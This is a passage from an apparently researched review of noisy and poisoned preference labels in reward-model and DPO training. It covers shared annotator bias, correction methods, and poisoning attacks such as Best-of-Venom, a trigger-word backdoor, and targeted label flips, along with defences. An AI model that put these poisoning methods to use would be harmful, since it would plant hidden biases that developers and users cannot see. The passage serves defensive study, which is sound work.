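With only two annotators in each group, these reversals can't show whether the groups are biased, because independent mistakes could produce just as many. Ignoring ties, if all four annotators were right with probability 0.82 and erred independently, the groups would still name opposite winners in about 9 per cent of the pairs where each group agrees internally, because both members of a group would sometimes make the same mistake by chance. With 20 annotators in each group, nearly all the reversals caused by chance would disappear, while those caused by a group's bias would remain.

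Three AI judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges and the crowd may share preferences, possibly because developers trained the judges on labels from similar crowdworkers, an explanation that Jha proposes but could not test. The crowd's labels may also be less noisy than the experts', since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all pairs.

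Averaging over many pairs hid the difference between the groups. Jha ranked the six chatbots in each data set by win rate, and the order was the same whichever group supplied the labels. That was partly luck, because changing the group typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about 2 percentage points. With ten chatbots, the estimated chance that the order would change is 86 per cent. A reward model learns from the labels on individual pairs, so a stable ranking of chatbots is little reassurance about what it has learned.

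Crowdworkers who secretly ask a chatbot for the answer would bring AI models' errors into human panels. Suppose nine annotators are each right with probability 0.7, but four of them paste the pair into the same chatbot, which is also right with probability 0.7. The majority's accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.75, which is lower than three independent annotators would achieve, although the developer would still see votes from nine people.

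### Modelling the shared bias

If annotators share a bias to different degrees, a developer can in principle remove it. Suppose one judge's score is quality plus a bonus for length, and another's is quality plus twice that bonus. Doubling the first score and subtracting the second leaves only quality, while averaging the two leaves one and a half times the bonus. The effective number of votes describes how much averaging can achieve, so it doesn't limit this method. But if both judges give the same bonus, no combination of their scores can separate length from quality.

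*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by treating each judge's score as a mixture of quality, biases that several judges share, and the judge's own noise. The method finds which judges' scores rise and fall together, separates links between particular judges from influences on many judges, and splits those influences into a few factors. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality.

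When AI judges scored scientific peer reviews, one of the remaining factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. This suggests that the judges reacted to length in similar ways, although Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

They tested two versions of the method with 11 to 20 small AI models as judges. One version uses only the correlations between pairs of judges. The other compares three groups of judges at a time. On five sets of comparisons, the percentages of correct labels were:

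| Data | Majority vote | CARE, pairs of judges | CARE, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The version of CARE with three groups beat majority voting every time, which counts against Kohli's conclusion that no method of combining votes can help much. Kohli argues that the same limit applies to CARE but did not test CARE. The version that uses pairs of judges did worse than majority voting on three of the five sets, so a developer without an answer key could easily pick the wrong version.

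CARE works only if quality is the strongest factor the judges have in common. If a shared preference for length is stronger, the method treats length as quality and removes actual quality as a bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples as a safeguard, which works if the raters do not share that preference.

Their proof for the version with pairs of judges also assumes that the judges' responses to quality and to the bias follow unrelated patterns. In the simplest case, where all judges respond equally to quality, any who like length must be balanced by others who dislike it. The proof allows small departures from this assumption, but a taste that every judge shares equally is a large departure. The three-group version requires the groups' errors to be independent given quality and the shared bias.

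Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, address a different decision. A pair already has a label, and the developer can accept it, ask another annotator to check it, request a fresh label, or pay for a final ruling. In their model, the probability that a check supports the current label is

$$\sigma(\pm w + d)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, w is the reliability of the check, and d is the push from a shared bias, which is zero if the bias is absent. The sign before w is plus if the label is right and minus if it is wrong.

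With w = 1 and no bias, checks support a right label 73 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27 per cent. If a bias pushes towards the wrong label with d = 2, checks support the wrong label 73 per cent of the time. A developer who treats the checks as independent then becomes more and more certain, as checks accumulate, that the wrong label is right. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever d is larger than w.

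JABER instead keeps track of both explanations, that the label is right and there is no bias, or that the label is wrong and the bias is present. Suppose the developer is initially 70 per cent sure of the label and 30 per cent sure of the bias. At d = 2, she ends up about 84 per cent sure of the label however many checks she buys, because both explanations predict exactly the same results. She can only tell them apart with a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label that the bias affects less. JABER calculates when that evidence is worth its price.

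JABER's gains in simulation were modest. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, its combined penalty for checks and errors was on average 4.65 per cent lower than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. In one setting with a heavy penalty for errors, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent for a method that ignored shared bias. But these simulations gave JABER the true strength of each bias and its effect on each kind of check. A developer would have to estimate both from pairs with known answers.

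### The measurement that would settle it

With a trustworthy answer key, two labels per pair are enough to detect shared errors. Suppose annotators are wrong 30 per cent of the time. On 1,000 pairs, two annotators whose errors were independent would both be wrong on about 90. In the earlier example, where a fifth of pairs mislead most people, both would be wrong on about 130. The count would typically vary by only about 9 by chance, so 2,000 labels would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

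Predicting how a panel will perform takes more labels, because the same pairwise correlation can lead to very different majorities. A developer could collect nine or more labels per pair, randomly draw smaller panels from them, and plot the error rate against panel size for each kind of pair, as Epping and colleagues did for blood cells. If errors fall as panels grow for every kind of pair, the results support using panels. If errors rise on pairs where the worse answer is longer or more confident, annotators share a bias on those pairs.

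The data must also record who gave each label. Otherwise, a developer cannot tell whether everyone tends to mislabel a pair or only the annotators from one firm do. Having some annotators label the same pair twice would help distinguish one-off mistakes from consistent ones.

Few preference data sets allow any of these checks. MultiPref has four labels per pair but no independent answer key. Jha could not use PRISM, where no two people rate the same item, or HelpSteer2, which does not record who gave which rating. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of hate-speech labels, had three labels per post and could not determine whether a 2–1 split reflected different standards or one person misreading. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that labels from ordinary chatbot users are even harder to check, because the users write their own prompts and the company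 cannot require them to label a pair again.

The answer key has to come from something other than the annotators' impressions, such as running the code or looking up the source, so the measurement only works for pairs with a checkable answer. On questions of taste, a high correlation between annotators may come from a shared bias or just from most people wanting the same thing.

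## How much noise or hostile labelling it takes to change a trained model

Grouping labels is worthwhile only if the errors it removes would otherwise have changed the trained model. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons and combines information from similar pairs, so it can tolerate some wrong labels even without grouping. How many it can tolerate depends mainly on whether the errors follow a pattern.

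### How many labels are wrong

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier work and concluded that 20 to 40 per cent of the preference labels used in training are noisy. Some of the rates they collected are:

| Who gave the labels | Data | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
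| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Answers on Reddit | 26% |

Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference, but they do not say what served as the ground truth for each figure. If it was another person's opinion, the figure measures disagreement rather than error. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that crowdworkers agree with each other on only 60 to 70 per cent of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and annotators err independently, an error rate of 23 per cent would produce 65 per cent agreement. Agreement this low could also occur without any errors,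 because two honest annotators in the Bradley-Terry model disagree 39 per cent of the time when one answer scores 1 higher than the other. The error rate could also be higher than 23 per cent, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, with the data in a different order each time. For about a quarter of the pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. When GPT-4 labelled a separate set of pairs, it agreed with the original label on 16 per cent of the 500 pairs where the models' scores contradicted that label most strongly, and on 96 per cent of the 500 where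 the scores supported it most strongly.

A new reward model trained only on the most disputed tenth of the data did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and so did one trained on the next tenth. The sorting makes this likely because it picks out labels that contradict the rest of the data, so the result does not prove that the rest is right. The ten models learn any bias that most annotators share, and labels from annotators who do not share it will then count as disputed.

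### Errors without a pattern

To measure how noise affects training, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to label which answer in each pair was better, then corrupted those labels at rates from 5 to 50 per cent. They trained a small language model on each set with DPO, using one label per pair and no panels. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

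Below 30 per cent noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 per cent noise and did harm only at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both cite the 30-point loss as a reason to worry about noise, but it applies only when labels are close to random.

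A theorem from Liang and colleagues helps to explain this shape. If a share P of correct labels favours answer A and a share ε of all labels flips at random, a model trained by DPO on enough data prefers A with probability

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

Flipping labels with probability ε moves every preference closer to one half by the same factor, so no preference reverses while ε is below one half. But weaker preferences take more labels to detect. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1−2ε)², as it does when annotators reverse their votes.

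| Labels flipped | Learned preference for A if P = 0.9 | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.54 | 100 times |

Panels therefore seem to offer little benefit against moderate random noise for the extra votes they require. A panel of three independent annotators cuts the error rate from 30 per cent to about 22. If the results of Gao and colleagues carry over, that reduction would raise the win rate by less than ten points while requiring three times as many votes.

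Gao and colleagues also tried two other remedies. A stronger drift penalty did not help in general. Dropping pairs with no clearly better answer helped when errors were mostly on those pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against uniform flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the same reward model that defined the right answers.

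A developer without such a model might instead drop the labels that fit worst during training. Liang and colleagues show why this is difficult with DPO. Suppose 30 per cent of labels are flipped and 60 per cent of people prefer the better answer in each pair. A correct label on one pair is then sure to fit better than a flipped label on another only once the model's predictions are within 4 percentage points of their final values. Their method, ROPO, changes the loss to give less weight to labels far from the model's predictions, and alternates training with dropping the labels that fit worst. They report that ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4 per cent even with 40 per cent artificial noise.

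### More data instead of cleaner data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons used to train it. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the annotators. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and scored the chosen answer with the large model. The gain over an average answer closely followed

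$$a+b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted constants. Under this law, each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6 per cent of them differed from the noiseless ones. The law still fitted, although the share of variation it explained fell from 99 to 95 per cent for the smallest reward model and from 99 to 96 per cent for the next larger one. These percentages describe the shape of the curve, not its height, so they do not measure how much the noise reduced quality. The researchers suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out, but they did not measure how many more.

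The noise in this experiment was also fairly harmless, because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on pairs of answers of similar quality and don't consistently favour one kind of answer.

Panels look somewhat better under the law than in the uniform-noise calculation. With a fixed number of votes, using panels of nine leaves a ninth as many pairs, so the loss is slightly smaller than that from a tenfold cut in data. Cleaner labels might make up for this loss, but Aouad and colleagues used one label per pair, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

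### Errors that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues tested a harder kind of noise, in which label errors depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. Pairs that met a threshold always got the wrong label, and the others kept the right one. This resembles the earlier example of misleading pairs, where most annotators make the same mistake.

On one data set, HH Golden, the results for a language model with a billion parameters were striking. Accuracy is how often the trained model ranks clean test pairs correctly. The win rate is how often the AI model DeepSeek-V3, used as judge, picks the trained model's answer over the starting model's, so a rate below 50 per cent means that training made the answers worse.

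| Labels flipped | DPO: accuracy | DPO: win rate | FA-DPO: accuracy | FA-DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 88.7 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 34.1 | 99.2 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 30.0 | 98.1 | 82.9 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 26.9 | 98.8 | 78.6 |

With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the DPO model still ranked more than 90 per cent of test pairs correctly, but the answers it generated lost to the starting model's about two-thirds of the time. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

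The effect was much smaller on a second data set, UltraFeedback, where DPO's win rate fell from 67 per cent to 56 with a fifth of labels flipped, but was 64 with two-fifths flipped. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to HH Golden's chosen and rejected answers coming from clearly different distributions, which makes a wrong pattern easier to overfit. They did not flip labels uniformly on the same data, so the experiment does not show how much worse patterned noise is than uniform noise.

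Methods designed for uniform noise gave only partial protection. On HH Golden, ROPO's win rate fell from 81 per cent with a tenth of labels flipped to 49 per cent with two-fifths flipped.

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, flipping-aware DPO or FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair. If p is the model's probability that the labelled answer is better, the chance of seeing that label is

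$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Training then maximises this quantity instead of p. Suppose the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.2. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the label with a force of 0.8. With FA-DPO, the force depends on the estimated flip probability. It is 0.49 if the estimate is 0.1 and zero if the estimate is 0.5. If the estimate is 0.8, FA-DPO pushes the model away from the label with a force of 0.14.

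FA-DPO has to estimate the flip probabilities from the same corrupted labels it trains on. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the method first fits the flip probabilities using what the language model has learned early in training, then alternates between updating the two. This worked well on flips that followed a simple rule. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was more accurate with 40 per cent of labels flipped than with 10, perhaps because a larger block of flips is easier to recognise. But a taste that most annotators show throughout the data is itself a general pattern, so the method would have no basis for treating those labels as flipped.

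Xu and colleagues gave each pair one label, so they did not test panels of annotators. A panel would not help if every annotator misjudged the same pairs.

### Why a few consistent labels can outweigh many random ones

Suppose a data set holds 100,000 comparisons, of which 500 concern a particular medicine, and honest annotators favour the accurate answer in 450 of those 500. If 30 per cent of all labels flip at random, about 330 of the 500 still favour accuracy, and the reward model learns the right preference, though a weaker one. If instead only 300 labels are flipped, all of them among the 450, then 150 labels favour the accurate answers and 350 favour the inaccurate ones. A reward model that can recognise the subject learns to prefer inaccurate answers about it, although 99.7 per cent of all labels are unchanged. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set hardly changes, because only one pair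 in 200 concerns the medicine.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out a general limit for a simplified version of DPO, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is. Every flipped label then pushes training in a fixed direction. If no single flip pushes harder than B, the combined push of K flips is at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

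where μ measures how closely the most similar two directions line up, from 0 to 1. A hundred flips in unrelated directions can push at most 10 times as hard as one flip. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 33 times, and with μ = 1 it is 100 times.

By the same formula, no choice of K labels can turn the honest model into the attacker's model if doing so takes a stronger push than this limit allows. A varied data set is therefore harder to attack than one full of near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on real preferences with at most 401 pairs, in cases where they knew a successful attack existed, so the tests don't show what share of a full-sized data set an attacker would need.

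### What attacks on preference data have achieved

The best-known experiments are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attacker who added fake comparisons to two public data sets to make a language model mention a company or group more often, and always favourably or always unfavourably.

A reward model trained on Anthropic's clean data preferred the attacker's kind of answer to the original preferred answer 22 per cent of the time. Adding fake comparisons equal to 4.6 per cent of the original number raised this to 88 per cent. In a larger set of comparisons taken from Reddit votes, fake pairs equal to 1 per cent of the data raised the figure from 65 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 per cent in both cases.

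Training the language model then amplified the effect. In most experiments, one round of training at least doubled how often the model produced the answers the attacker wanted. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that looking for suspicious pairs was ineffective, because the fake pairs closely resembled real ones. Using separate data for the reward model and for the language model's initial training reduced the attack's effect.

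They also describe two related attacks by other researchers. Rando and Tramèr's attack made a language model more likely to give harmful answers when a certain word appeared in the prompt. In *RLHFPoison*, false labels on selected pairs made a model write longer replies.

An attacker who supplies whole comparisons has more power than a dishonest annotator, who can only label the answers she is given. In *Best-of-Venom*, the attacker wrote the favoured answers and chose every label on the fake pairs. A developer could have an honest panel check such pairs, but Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test this. The reward model trained on clean data agreed with about 58 per cent of the most common kind of fake label in Anthropic's data, and with 80 per cent in the Reddit data. If honest annotators judged similarly, they would approve many of the fake pairs.

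In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how many comparisons an attacker must add to produce a chosen model. According to Yang and colleagues, these limits grow in proportion to the size of the original data set, so a larger data set raises the number of comparisons an attacker needs but does not lower the share. Nika and colleagues also conclude that, when the attacker's target is far away, DPO tends to stay closer to its starting model under attack than RLHF does. Their analysis does not include panels or annotator records.

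### Training methods that withstand flipped labels

Yang, Xu and Lai later studied defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They took 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, flipped 48,000 of the labels (30 per cent), and trained a simplified model on the result. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far this model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference.

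| Training method | Random flips | Flips on influential pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO after trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

With ordinary DPO, false labels that served a common aim moved the model seven times as far as the same number of random false labels.

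The correction for random flips worked very well against them but increased the damage from both kinds of deliberate attack. Like the earlier correction for reversed votes, it pushes every preference further from one half, so it exaggerates the reversal when attackers have already reversed a preference.

Trimming does not try to identify false labels. It ranks the pairs by how far a flip could push training and removes the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to withstand. For N pairs, the flips that remain can shift the average push by at most

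$$\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

where δ is the largest possible effect of a flip among the pairs that are left. The developer must add to this the error from throwing away good data. In the experiment, trimming removed every false label when the attack was on the most influential pairs. In the targeted attack it caught only 42 per cent of them, so it discarded about 20,000 false labels and 28,000 correct ones, and the model ended up further off than with no defence at all.

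Combining trimming with a pull towards the starting model reduced the distance in the targeted attack to 0.118. The pull alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming contributed little. WDPO, a method for data that differ from the conditions of use, reduced it to 0.103, but its distance was still 0.096 when no labels were false, which is a disadvantage if attacks are rare. In further tests on three data sets, the combined defence beat ordinary DPO when 20 to 30 per cent of labels were false, but with fewer false labels it could do more harm than the attack.

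The guarantee for trimming also fails if the developer underestimates K, and she loses good data if she overestimates it. Trimming 30 per cent of a clean data set moved the model by 0.018, less than half the effect of random flips.

All of these methods treat labels as anonymous, so they could not use the fact that 500 of the false labels came from the same five people. An annotator filter is designed to detect that pattern.

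### Forged votes on leaderboards

A small number of forged votes can change the order of two closely ranked chatbots on a public leaderboard, even though leaderboards pool thousands of votes on each chatbot, far more than any panel casts on a pair. Suppose the lower chatbot has won 50 per cent of its 20,000 comparisons and the higher one has won 51 per cent. If the leaderboard ranked by win rate alone, about 410 forged wins for the lower chatbot would close the gap. If the higher one had won 55 per cent, it would take about 2,200. The guarantee described earlier, which covers some rankings on Arena against about 2,000 forged votes, is therefore useful mainly where the gaps are large.

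Forged votes can do further harm if developers train on them. Arena has published a set of about 140,000 comparisons, and 410 forged votes would be 0.3 per cent of it. That is a smaller share than the fake comparisons in either *Best-of-Venom* experiment, and Arena voters have less control over what a model learns because they cannot write the answers. But the forged votes would all favour one chatbot, so a reward model could learn to prefer that chatbot's style.

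### An experiment that would compare the methods

None of these training experiments tests panels, set comparisons and annotator filters against coordinated annotators on the same data. Such an experiment would need pairs with a checkable answer, such as programs that either run or crash, and a harmless target for the attack, such as making the model prefer programs with a certain style of comment. Suppose that 5 per cent of pairs involve this style of comment, and that 900 annotators give 100 labels each. Ninety of them coordinate to mislabel those pairs, while the rest are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another.

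The developer could spend the 90,000 labels on 90,000 pairs with one vote each or on 10,000 pairs with nine votes each. In the same reading time, annotators could instead compare about 18,000 pairs of five-answer sets. The developer could add an annotator filter to each design.

Who chooses which pairs each annotator labels would probably matter as much as the method. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the attackers supply only a tenth of the labels on target pairs. About 63 per cent of single labels on those pairs would still be right, so the false ones would weaken the preference without reversing it. Nine-vote panels would raise that share to 79 per cent. A filter would have only about five target labels from each attacker to examine, but that may be enough to detect an attacker if all five are wrong.

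If annotators choose their own pairs, the attackers have enough labels to control the result on every target pair. With single labels, a filter could identify the attackers, but removing them would leave those pairs unlabelled. With panels of nine, the attackers could make the panels give the wrong answer on all 500 target pairs by casting five votes on each, or about 28 votes per attacker. Each pair would still have four honest votes, so a filter that removed the attackers would bring accuracy back to about 78 per cent, with ties settled by a coin toss. Panels and filters would therefore work only in combination here. Set comparisons should not help, since one false label reverses the whole comparison.

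As controls, the experiment should include the same number of false labels scattered at random and a group of honest annotators who all happen to like the target feature. For every design, the researchers would have to train a language model and test it separately on the target feature and on everything else, because in *Best-of-Venom* overall accuracy barely changed while the way the reward model scored the attacker's subject changed completely.
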